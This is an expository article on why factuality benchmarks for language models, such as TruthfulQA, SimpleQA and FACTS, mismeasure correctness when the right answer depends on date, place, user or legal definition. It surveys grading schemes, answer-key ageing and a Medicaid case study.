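# Limits of factuality benchmarks for language models when correctness depends on the context of use

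## What factuality benchmarks measure and how context can change the right answer

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts that researchers use to measure how often a language model's statements are true. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them. Most of these benchmarks grade each response against one or more reference answers written in advance. This works for "Who was president of the United States in 1955?" because the answer is Dwight Eisenhower regardless of who asks or when. But the correct answer to "Is tap water safe to drink?" depends on where the person is.

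The context of use is the set of facts about a deployment that bear on an answer: the date, the place, the user and the user's purpose, any documents and instructions the model has received, and the consequences of a mistake. Benchmark questions usually include very little of this context, and how much they leave out depends on how the test works.

### The parts of a benchmark

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a useful example because its questions, answer keys and marking rules are all public. Its methods are still typical of factuality benchmarks, but it is no longer a hard test. In a January 2025 post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the same team judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long superseded, was probably close to human level on a two-choice version.

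TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Lin and colleagues wrote them to catch errors that models learn because people often make them in writing, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. The median question is nine words long, which leaves hardly any room to say who is asking or why.

The answer key lists true and false reference answers for each question, along with a supporting source such as a Wikipedia page. The true answers can vary widely in detail. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?" they range from Forest Lawn Memorial Park to just "in the U.S."

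The grader is the person or program that marks a response. In a multiple-choice test, it can be a line of code that compares the chosen letter with the correct one. Lin and colleagues marked answers by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and chose among thirteen labels such as "mostly true" and "sometimes true". Because this is slow, they also trained a version of GPT-3 to do it, using questions and answers labelled true or false. It matched the human verdict on 90 to 96 percent of answers in their validation tests. A language model used as a grader is called a model judge, and newer benchmarks often prompt a general-purpose model to do the job. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for a set of short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Its prompt gives the judge the question, the response and the correct answer, but nothing about the situation in which the question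 came up.

A scoring rule turns the marks into points. In TruthfulQA each label has a fixed value: 0.9 for "mostly true", 0.8 for a "qualified truth", 0.2 for "sometimes true". An abstention, such as "I have no comment", gets the full 1.0 because, under the benchmark's definition, an answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. Any answer that scores 0.5 or more counts as true. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, then reports the share of all questions answered correctly and the share correct among those attempted. A model that rarely attempts an answer can score poorly on the first measure and very well on the second, even before anyone decides how heavily to penalize errors.

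The best model's headline score on TruthfulQA in 2021 was 58 percent, against 94 percent for a human participant with internet access. Lin and colleagues pointed out that their questions did not come from a deployed system, so the score might overstate or understate how truthful a model would be in one. Even so, readers tend to take such a score as a measure of how truthful the model is in general.

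### Factuality, grounding and hallucination

Factuality means that a model's output agrees with the world. It gets confused with two related ideas, grounding and hallucination. Grounding is agreement with documents supplied to the model, whether or not those documents are accurate. Hallucination has no settled definition. Bang and colleagues use it for output that conflicts with what the model had access to. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the user's input and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data. Intrinsic hallucination is therefore roughly a failure of grounding. They criticize two widely cited surveys for counting plain factual errors as hallucinations too.

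Two examples about the Olympics from Bang and colleagues show how hallucination differs from factual error. In the first, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but under their definition it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the model's training data. In the second, the user supplies a document in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is where the Games were actually held, but the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

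A response can therefore pass on factuality and fail on grounding, and you can infer little about one from a score for the other. The Mars case also shows that whether the user wants factuality or grounding depends on context. "Mars" is the right answer because of the phrase "according to the document", and would be absurd if both the phrase and the document were removed.

A grader can check grounding against a supplied text, but checking factuality requires a reference outside the model, and Bang and colleagues concede that such a reference can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. This is partly because the facts it should describe vary by date and place.

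### Grades that ignore context and grades that include it

Factuality benchmarks usually assume that the grade depends only on the question and the response. Let q be the question, a the response, and g(q, a) the grade, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The headline score is the average of g(q, a) over all the questions. Lin and colleagues trained their judge on triples of this form, each with a question, an answer, and a label that depends only on those two.

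Now add c for the context of use and write the grade as g(q, a, c). Dropping the c does no harm as long as the grade comes out the same in every context from which people really ask. That holds for Eisenhower. Where it fails, g(q, a) has to stand for something, and in practice it stands for the grade in whatever context the question writer had in mind. Someone who deploys the model wants a different quantity, the average over their own users:

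G(q, a) = Σ p(c | q) · g(q, a, c)

where the sum runs over contexts and p(c | q) is the share of people asking q who are in context c. A model that can find out c, by asking or by reading it in its instructions, may also give different people different answers, and then a itself varies with c.

One way context can change a grade is by changing which answer is true. This is contextual correctness, where the same sentence is right in one context and wrong in another. Bang and colleagues found an example in TruthfulQA. For the question "In which countries in Asia is weed legal?", the reference answer is that recreational use is illegal in all of them. After the benchmark came out, Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time and then reversed course, so whether the reference answer was true depended on the date. The question also doesn't mention recreational use, so the reference answer doesn't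 help someone asking about medical cannabis.

Context can also change whether an answer is appropriate, meaning useful to the person who gets it, without changing whether it is true. "In the U.S." is a true answer to where Walt Disney's body lies and would pass in a quiz, but it is useless to someone trying to visit the grave. The TruthfulQA answer to "What happens if you wake a sleepwalker?" is that nothing in particular happens. Bang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 models instead advise against waking the person and give reasons, which the researchers consider more helpful. A parent whose child sleepwalks would probably agree. Similarly, the judge prompt in HalluLens accepts a number that rounds to the correct one, but how much rounding is harmless depends on what the number is for.

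TruthfulQA partly addresses this by scoring informativeness separately from truth. The human participant's answers were true 94 percent of the time, and both true and informative 87 percent of the time. But the informativeness grade also depends only on the question and answer. It measures how fully the answer addresses the question as worded, regardless of who reads it.

If context changes which answer is true, a benchmark writer can add the missing fact to the question or a date to the answer key. Neither step helps when context changes which answer is appropriate, because every candidate answer may already be true. To judge appropriateness, the grader needs to know something about who is asking and why.

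### The tap-water question

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compares 30 models on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, and shows a sample TruthfulQA item. The question is "Is tap water safe to drink?", and the model must choose between "No, tap water is unsafe to drink", "It depends on your current location" and "Yes, tap water is safe to drink." Only the answer about location is correct, and scoring is by exact match.

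Suppose that 100 people ask a model whether the tap water is safe to drink, and that 70 of them live where it is. (These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.) One model says "yes" to everybody. Another asks each person where they live and then answers for that place. Assume that people reply and that the model knows the local facts. In the table, which also includes two cruder strategies, "served" means that the person gets the right answer for their own tap.

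| What the model does | Mark if the key is "yes" | Mark if the key is "it depends" | People served, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| Asks where the person lives, then answers | 0 | 1 | up to 100 |
| Says "it depends" and stops | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Says "no" | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Of the first two models, the one that serves 70 people scores higher than the one that can serve all 100 when the key is "yes". Changing the key to "it depends" corrects the order, provided the grader accepts a question about location as equivalent to the reference answer.

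Even so, the marks in the "it depends" column poorly reflect how many people each answer serves. "Yes" and "no" both score zero, though "yes" serves more than twice as many people. A model that says only "it depends" gets full marks, though its answer, while not false for anyone, doesn't tell them whether to drink the water.

The table leaves out a middle course, which is to explain how the answer depends on location. *REAL* (2025), a paper on steering models by adjusting their internal activations, records such an answer to this question from the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any steering. The model said that safety varies by location, that treated tap water in developed countries is generally safe, and that one should check local guidelines. Readers can find their own case in an answer like that without another round of conversation. The tap-water question is therefore not very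 hard for a recent model, even a small one, and the weakness it exposes is in how answers are marked.

The key's answer, "it depends", is itself best only when the model doesn't know where the user is. If a hotel in a city with good water puts a chatbot in its rooms, and the chatbot's instructions include the hotel's address, the right answer is "yes". That answer would score zero against the TruthfulQA key.

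A fixed key reliably credits a context-dependent answer only if the question's writer foresaw the dependence and wrote it into the key. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a paper on steering models, prints TruthfulQA's questions and keys by category, and 11 of the 817 questions are in the category for those that turn on location. One is "Is it legal to possess cannabis?", with the key "It depends on which country you are in". The law category includes "In which countries in Europe is weed legal?", and its key says that recreational use is illegal everywhere except Georgia. The writers accounted for place but not for changes in the law over time. By September 2026, Business of Cannabis' *Global tracker* (2026) listed Germany, Malta and Luxembourg as having legalised adult possession, so an answer that names Germany now contradicts the key with good reason.

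A careful human grader can sometimes make up for reference answers that omit a relevant condition. Under the TruthfulQA marking scheme, a correct but hedged answer can earn 0.8 as a qualified truth, even if no reference answer mentions the condition. The automated judge was less reliable with such answers. Lin and colleagues report that it tended to misclassify them, and in one of the errors they list, it marked as false a response about swallowing powdered glass that began by explaining that the outcome depends on the size of the particles.

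Even a correct answer key does not guarantee consistent marking. *Inference-Time Intervention* prints results for two questions that share the key "It depends on which country you are in". One asks how old you must be to buy alcohol, and the model answered that in the United States you must be 21. The other asks whether it is legal to own an assault rifle, and the model answered that it is legal in the United States. Both answers name the country they apply to, but the rifle answer was marked true and the alcohol answer false.

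## Choosing questions that have only one answer

The surest way to avoid answers that depend on context is to exclude the questions that call for them. Most recent factuality benchmarks do this by screening candidate questions before testing and keeping those whose answer is the same for everyone who might ask, so that graders need only the question and the response.

### SimpleQA's rules for accepting a question

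*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short questions mentioned above. Human writers had to give every question a single, indisputable answer, so they usually specified the kind of answer in the question. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. Asking "which city" or "which company" fixes this. Writers also had to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date".

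The answer also had to stay the same over time. Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* could change as new seasons came out, so a question about him had to name a season. Writers couldn't add "as of 2023" to a question, because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the set contrived. These rules steer writers toward finished events and away from current prices, office-holders and laws, which people often ask about because they change.

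A second writer then answered each question without seeing the first writer's answer, and judged whether the answer was unique and timeless. Wei and colleagues dropped a question if the two answers differed or the second writer had doubts. They also required sources from two different websites. To make the test hard, they kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had answered incorrectly.

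To test the screening, they gave 1,000 of the surviving questions to a third person. After excluding that person's mistakes and the grader's, they estimated that about 3 percent of the questions were faulty. Some lacked context, which two people had overlooked, such as questions that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at a Canadian exhibition, which happened in both 2014 and 2015. A third asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, for which reputable websites gave different dates.

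### What SimpleQA Verified changed

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, mostly for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. The Google researchers removed questions that shared a source page, near-duplicates (119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and questions on over-represented topics. They removed only 145 of the 3,326 discarded questions because the answer was ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

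But only 1,218 questions were left when Haas and colleagues made that check, so it removed about 12 percent of what they examined, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since Haas and colleagues also discarded numerical questions whose sources differed by more than 5 percent. Selection probably explains some of the gap too, because at earlier stages they had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which can happen when the answer key is wrong.

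They also changed how close a number has to be. The original grader required a match to the last significant figure, and so it had rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key said 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues wrote an acceptable range into each numerical key. Small counts still have to match exactly, medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1 percent, and very large ones about 5 percent. With the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score is the F-score, the harmonic mean of SimpleQA's two measures.)

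The new margins are more sensible than the old rule, but they depend on the size of the number rather than on how it will be used. One model wrote that organisers had shortened the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour to 103 kilometres. The reference answer is 105 kilometres, with an accepted range of 103 to 107, so the model's answer now passes. That margin is fine for a quiz but less suitable for someone comparing finishing times.

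The grader's instructions also depend on the screening having worked. They class "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about" as not attempted when the question is about Barack Obama's children, which is fair because the question gives his full name. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one gets the same mark. This is a sensible way to stop models from listing guesses when a question has one answer. But if the screening misses an ambiguous question, a response that points out the ambiguity gets no credit for doing so.

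### The four parts of the FACTS suite

SimpleQA tests what a model can recall without looking anything up. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader Google suite of four tests, each with its own standard for a factual answer.

| Part | What the model works from | What counts as a factual answer | Best accuracy, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Its own memory | One short answer that a Wikipedia page supports | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
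| Search | A web search tool | One short answer that three raters judged correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years | 83.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Grounding | A supplied document | A response that deals with the request and makes no claim the prompt fails to support | 74.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Multimodal | An image and its own memory | A response that covers the essential facts on a human-written list and contradicts neither the list, the image nor common knowledge | 46.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

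The FACTS Score is the plain average of its four component scores, so it mixes factuality with grounding. OpenAI's o3 scored 52.0 overall, which doesn't reflect either its 74.8 percent on Search or its 36.2 percent on Grounding.

The Parametric questions are based on what many people want to know, which is an improvement on having writers invent them. Cheng and colleagues then keep only questions that ask for a single fact with a single stable answer, and drop those on which reliable sources disagree unless a simple correction resolves the disagreement. Some answers still depend on context that the questions leave out. One question asks for the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical reagent, and answers from 203 to 206 °C count as correct. Boiling points vary with pressure, so that range applies at normal atmospheric pressure. Another asks for the boxer Cristian Mijares's record, which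 will stay at 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws only if he never fights again.

The five-year rule in the Search part is a little odd, because people use search largely for things that change, such as opening hours or election results, and the rule removes those questions. The remaining questions are hard for other reasons. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the suite doesn't cover fast-changing information.

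One Multimodal example remained ambiguous. The user supplied a photograph of a Mexican locomotive and asked what it was and what year "it" was introduced. The model answered that the locomotive line dated from 1939 and that this engine was built in 1945. The list of essential facts gave 1949, and the judge marked the response as a contradiction. But "introduced" could refer to the design, the individual engine or its entry into service with a particular railway. The model at least distinguished the first two, although the list included only one date.

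### The leading scores

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro led when Google launched the suite in December 2025, with a FACTS Score of 68.8 percent, and that it reached 72.1 percent accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5 percent for its predecessor. By March 2026, the Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on Search (85.56 percent) and Parametric (78.93 percent), and GPT-5.2 as the leader on Grounding (76.17 percent). In August 2026, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a new model from Thomson Reuters, reported overall factuality scores between 59.8 and 82.6 percent for large recent models.

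SimpleQA Verified scores from different months are hard to compare because the instructions have changed. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI has told models since 27 August 2026 that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 percent, so the scores partly measured willingness to guess. Among the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent, and the group retired the old scores.

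Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that on questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Which model is more factual depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, even when every question has exactly one right answer.

### Marking long answers one claim at a time

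A short answer key can't be used to mark a biography or a page of advice. Evaluators usually break such text into separate claims and check each one, so the single-answer rule still applies, but to individual claims.

Min et al. (2023) introduced this method in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies, split each one into short statements containing one piece of information each, and measured the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58 percent. Biographies suited the method because most of their content is specific and not open to debate, so here too the choice of topic helped exclude questions with more than one answer.

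*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAFE, which checks facts against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the response into facts, rewrites each one to stand alone, checks that it is relevant to the question, and then runs searches to see whether the results support it. SAFE's labels matched those of human annotators for 72 percent of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as human annotation.

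"Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models" scores a response by the harmonic mean of precision, the share of its facts that are supported, and recall, which measures whether it contains enough supported facts. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported facts and K is the number a reader wants. A response with 20 facts, all supported, scores 1 if K is 20 but about 0.48 if K is 64, one of the values in the paper. The rule uses a single number for how much detail a reader wants, although that varies with who the reader is and what they are doing.

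Splitting also causes trouble when a claim is true only under a condition stated elsewhere in the text. Suppose a model writes, "This section is for homes on the city supply. The water is safe to drink without a filter." Splitting separates the second sentence from the condition in the first. SAFE's rewriting step is meant to repair lost references, for example by replacing "it" with a name. But its prompt includes an instruction not to add factual claims to the statement, so the model may well leave out the condition. A search might then turn up homes with lead pipes or contaminated wells, and SAFE would mark down a correct answer.

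The same loss of context can cause a dangerous answer to be marked correct. For example, a response might open by saying it is about babies under one year old, and later say that honey soothes a cough. If the claim about honey is checked without the opening, there is plenty of support for it. But it is bad advice for babies, because honey can give them botulism.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that the smallest possible claims are the wrong unit to check. They propose adding only the context a claim needs to stand alone. This involves a trade-off, because each added detail may itself be wrong and makes it harder to tell which part of the claim failed.

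A benchmark can also leave some claims without a verdict. *FactBench* (Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and sorted the claims in the responses into supported, unsupported and "undecidable", meaning that the retrieved evidence neither backs nor contradicts the claim. This is more honest than forcing a verdict, but the label doesn't show whether a claim is undecidable because it is obscure, because it is an opinion, or because it leaves out a condition that its truth depends on. Undecidable claims can also lower a model's score. The largest Llama 3.1 model did no better than a much smaller version, and sometimes worse, which the researchers attributed to more subjective writing and hence more undecidable content.

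The final step, comparing a claim with a text, is less reliable than it looks. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five leading automatic factuality metrics on 11 datasets of summaries, question answering and answers based on retrieved documents. The metrics' results were inconsistent with one another and often gave a wrong estimate of a system's overall performance. They were also biased against heavy paraphrase and against output that drew on distant parts of the source. The second bias matters for conditional answers because a rule and its exception are often pages apart, so these metrics are likely to underrate a response that correctly combines them.

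### The case for the single-answer rule

These difficulties are a good argument for short questions with one answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grader's verdicts and disagreed with two. In the FACTS suite, the two judges chosen for the Grounding test agreed with human raters on 76 and 72 percent of 320 long responses. The comparison is rough, since Wei and colleagues never studied their grader formally, but the gap is wide. A grader that errs on one response in four will make it harder to tell whether this month's model recalls more than last month's.

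Short answers are also easy to mark, so anyone can rerun the test, and a developer who disputes an answer key can check the source. Expert judgments of whether an answer suits a particular person often cannot be checked against anything so definite.

Models still need factual recall when correctness depends on context. A model that prompts the user for their location still has to recall facts about the water there. Wei and colleagues are also hard to fault for overclaiming, because they describe SimpleQA as measuring factuality only for short questions with one verifiable answer and leave open whether that ability carries over to long responses.

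### From filtered questions to unfiltered ones

Some arithmetic shows how little a SimpleQA score pins down about the full range of questions people ask. Let s be the share of real questions that would survive the filter, F the accuracy on those, and R the accuracy on the rest. Accuracy over all questions is then

A = s · F + (1 − s) · R

Suppose that half the questions a model is asked have only one answer, and that it answers 72 percent of those correctly. Its accuracy on the other half could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 36 to 86 percent. A better benchmark of single-answer questions would measure the 72 percent figure more precisely but leave the range for overall accuracy almost as wide.

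One half is a plausible value for s. *AmbigQA* (Min et al., 2020) annotated 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, taken from an older benchmark that gave each question a short answer. More than half were ambiguous. Search queries are terser than many chatbot messages, so the share may differ in chatbot messages.

In practice, R is probably at least somewhat related to F, because a model with poor recall will do badly on both kinds of question. But R also depends on whether the model notices that something is missing and what it does next, and SimpleQA's filter removes the questions that would test this.

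The benchmark score may also underestimate F. The builders selected questions that models got wrong, so accuracy on ordinary single-answer questions is probably higher. Haas and colleagues also found that models with search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, and many deployed chatbots have such tools.

The length of an answer also affects whether a model gets a fact right. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares answers to the same factual questions asked one at a time and asked together in a longer request, with five facts to check in each long answer. Across 16 models, the answers often did not match. A model may give a date correctly when asked only for the date but get it wrong in an essay. A score from isolated questions therefore does not necessarily carry over to long answers, even when the facts are identical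 and don't depend on context.

### Keys with several readings or several levels of precision

A benchmark builder can keep an ambiguous question and list an answer for each possible meaning, as Min, Michael and colleagues did in *AmbigQA*. One of its questions asks in which season Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, so the answer key lists both seasons, each with a reworded question that it answers. The SimpleQA grader's instructions contain a question about the same marriage, but with the word "legally" added, which leaves only season 7.

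The AmbigQA score compares the model's set of answers with the set in the key. A response of "season 7" has perfect precision but includes only one of the two answers, which gives an F-score of two thirds. A response that gives both seasons without choosing between them gets full marks, but under the SimpleQA Verified rules it would count as not attempted and get no credit.

Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to longer answers in *ASQA*, which has about 6,300 ambiguous questions. The expected answer is a short passage that explains how the readings differ. To mark it, a second model tries to answer each reworded question from the passage. This checks whether readers could find their own case in the response. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also pairs each answer with the condition under which it holds, so that a grader can mark both.

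Such keys work well when there are two or three readings, but they are much less practical for the tap-water question, which has as many answers as there are water supplies. Annotators can list only the readings they think of and can find sources for. People also don't always want a full list. A fan who has just watched the season 7 wedding doesn't need to hear about season 5, but a model that had this context and gave only the season 7 answer would lose a third of the marks.

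*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces GRANOLA, which addresses questions whose correct answers differ in precision. For example, "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to when Barack Obama was born. GRANOLA's answer keys list answers from the most specific to the least. A response counts as accurate if it matches any of them, and a separate informativeness score gives more credit for a more specific match.

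A graded key changes what a model should do when it is unsure. If the key contains only the full date, "1961" gets no credit, so the model may as well guess a day. Yona and colleagues tested a method that draws several answers from the model and then gives the most specific answer on which they agree. If the samples name different days in 1961, the response is "1961". Under the graded keys, accuracy was nearly 20 points higher on average than with ordinary generation, and the gain was larger for obscure people and places. Some answers marked wrong under a single-answer key therefore reflect partial knowledge that the model expressed too precisely.

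Yona later worked on SimpleQA Verified, which uses numerical ranges to apply a similar idea to quantities. In both cases, the benchmark's builders decide in advance how much to value precision, and their decision is the same whether someone is writing a quick historical summary or filling in a form that asks for the day.

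## Answers that change with date, place and legal definition

Benchmark builders can also keep questions whose answers vary, as long as each question includes the date or place it is about and the answer key has a separate answer for each date or place. This recovers many of the questions that single-answer filters remove, but somebody has to collect all the answers and, in some designs, keep them up to date.

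### Putting the date or place in the question

In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) took questions from four existing datasets and asked annotators whether each answer depended on when or where someone asked. Up to 30 percent of the questions had answers that change over time. In Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, about 16.5 percent had answers that depended on context.

Questions whose answers depend on place were scarce because the annotators who built the older datasets had often rejected them as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi made their own by deleting the place name from questions that had one. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for someone in the United States and 1 October 1996 for someone in Nigeria. For questions whose answers depend on time, crowdworkers wrote down the current answer, the previous one, and when each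 took effect. Zhang and Choi could then ask the same question for several dates by adding a phrase such as "as of 2017".

The researchers also asked the questions without naming a place, to see which place a system would assume. The answers of a system that looked things up in Wikipedia matched the answer key for the intended place only 6.1 percent of the time, but were correct for at least one place on the annotators' list 22.6 percent of the time. The system scored 23.8 percent when the intended place was the United States, 10 percent for India and 2.9 percent for places that rarely came up. The United States and India scores rest on only 42 and 20 examples, but they fit the researchers' guess that systems assume the places people ask about most. Naming the place raised the overall score from 6.1 to 25 percent.

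These scores are low partly because the grader accepted only exact matches. When Zhang and Choi answered a sample themselves, they matched the answer key on 34 percent of the place questions and 57 percent of the time questions. Some of their misses were dates written in a different format.

When the researchers replaced the system's 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a 2021 copy, accuracy on questions whose answers had changed rose only from 7.2 to 11.5 percent. Accuracy on questions whose answers had stayed the same was 26.6 percent. Further training on newer answers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

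### Answer keys that expire

FreshQA keeps its questions in the present tense and updates the answer key. For *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) collected 600 questions in four equal groups: questions whose answers almost never change, questions whose answers change over several years, questions whose answers change within a year, and questions with a false premise. Each question has a date for its next review, and the researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. In October 2024, the FreshLLMs project page was offering weekly updates.

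Sometimes a question's category has to change along with its answer. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 because he had no spouse, but it would become a fast-changing question if he remarried.

Vu and colleagues grade each response by two standards. They judge only the main answer under the relaxed standard, but under the strict standard they reject a response if any claim in it is false or out of date. A response that includes "as of my knowledge cutoff" passes the strict standard only if the fact clearly hasn't changed since the cutoff. This is fair in a test of current knowledge, but a response gets no credit for a warning that the answer may be out of date.

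In April 2023, no model without web access scored above 32 percent on the strict standard, and adding search results raised GPT-4's score by 49 points. Those models are obsolete, but a model can still give a correct answer from outdated information, as Vu and colleagues noticed. When they wrote, the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama was *Succession*, which had also won in 2020. A model trained in 2021 could therefore name the latest winner without knowing about the latest award.

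An updated answer key also makes scores harder to compare. If a model's score rises between March and September, the model may have improved, or some answers in the key may have changed to ones the model was already giving. The safest way to compare two models is to test both on the same day against the same version of the key.

Most benchmarks are not updated in this way. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five older ones against the facts of July 2025 to see how much this matters. A language model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. Automated searches of Wikipedia and the wider web then looked for the current answer, and a model judge compared it with the benchmark's answer. One outdated answer, in the SelfAware benchmark, gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken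 it.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Share of those with an expired key | Expired keys as a share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 14% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 10% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 20% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 11% | 28% | 3.2% |

The paper reports the first two columns separately. One of its peer reviewers multiplied them to get the third and objected that the result was small for three of the five benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues replied that the harm falls on the time-sensitive questions, where a key can penalize a model for a correct answer. But the reviewer's figure is the relevant one for interpreting a headline score. An expired key changes that score by at most a few points on most of these benchmarks, although that can be enough to reorder two leading models.

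The true figures may be even lower. When people checked 105 of the search results, they judged about 10 percent inaccurate, and a wrong search result can make a correct answer key look outdated. Ageing alone is especially unlikely to explain the 64 percent figure for BoolQ. Every BoolQ answer is yes or no, so a key becomes outdated only if the correct answer reverses, and even random answers would contradict only about half the keys.

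The results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions are also hard to reconcile. On 24.1 percent of the time-sensitive questions, its answer agreed with the search result but not with the key. Only 24.2 percent of the keys had expired, so the model would have had to know the new fact for almost all of them. Yet by the same figures, it was right on only about 17 percent of the questions whose keys were still correct. More likely, the judge sometimes matched the model's answer to the search result but failed to match it to a key that meant the same thing.

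Even so, the method could help find answer keys that a person should recheck. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of the search stage at $49.53 for 798 questions, or about six cents each.

### One question in 51 jurisdictions

If a rule also differs by place, knowing the date isn't enough to determine the answer. Feng (2026) studied this in *Right Number, Wrong State?* using Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. Each state has its own income limits, which official tables give as percentages of the federal poverty level.

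Feng asked about three of these limits as of July 2025: the highest limit for pregnancy coverage, the highest for infants under one, and the standard for parents and other caretakers. Feng repeated each question for the 50 states and the District of Columbia, changing only the jurisdiction, for a total of 153 questions.

The questions also have to define the income limit. When agencies assess an applicant, they can disregard income equal to five percentage points of the poverty level. Some tables add those points to the limit and others don't, so the same limit can appear as 200 or 205 percent. Each of Feng's questions therefore specifies whether to include the five points.

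Feng calculated the keys from two tables in MACStats, the data book of a federal commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. The pregnancy and infant values matched those of KFF, a health-policy research organisation, in 101 of 102 cases, and a footnote in MACStats explains the exception. There is no such check for the parent values, which depend on the commission's conversion of dollar amounts into percentages.

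Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question twice, with no web access and little or no reasoning, so the test measures recall rather than how a chatbot with both would perform. They were right in 48 to 68 percent of responses about pregnancy and infants, but in only 21 to 28 percent of those about parents. Claude gave another state's current value both times for 10 of the 153 questions, and GPT did so for 25. For infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT gave New York's value, 405 percent.

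To get these counts, Feng first excluded any wrong answer that also matched an earlier year's value for the state in question, or that state's value with the disregard handled the other way. The 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 distinct values for each limit, so a wrong answer will often match another state's value by chance. Counting every wrong answer that matches another state's value gives 37 for Claude and 47 for GPT. Excluding those that also match any number in the data book's rows for the state in question lowers the counts to 8 and 15.

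### The GT-FENG framework

In a second paper, Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, sets out a general method for deciding whether such an answer is right and, if it is wrong, which other rules it matches. The key is a function

G(q, j, t, d)

which gives the value that a rule sets for quantity q, in jurisdiction j, at time t, under definition d. The value can be a number, a yes or no, a category or a set. A question asks about one combination, (Q, J, T, D), and an answer A is contextually correct when

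A = G(Q, J, T, D)

This is a concrete version of the grade g(q, a, c) introduced earlier, with the context c reduced to a place, a date and a definition. In Feng's notation, q is the quantity rather than the whole question. If all the relevant rules are recorded, a program can grade the answer.

For a wrong answer, the evaluator searches a reference set R, which contains all the rules on file, for other combinations that have the same value. These make up the match set:

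M = {(q, j, t, d) in R : (q, j, t, d) ≠ (Q, J, T, D) and G(q, j, t, d) = A}

Each match has a shift, which lists the coordinates where it differs from the question. A match from another state has shift J, and one from another year has shift T. If nothing matches, the answer counts as unmatched.

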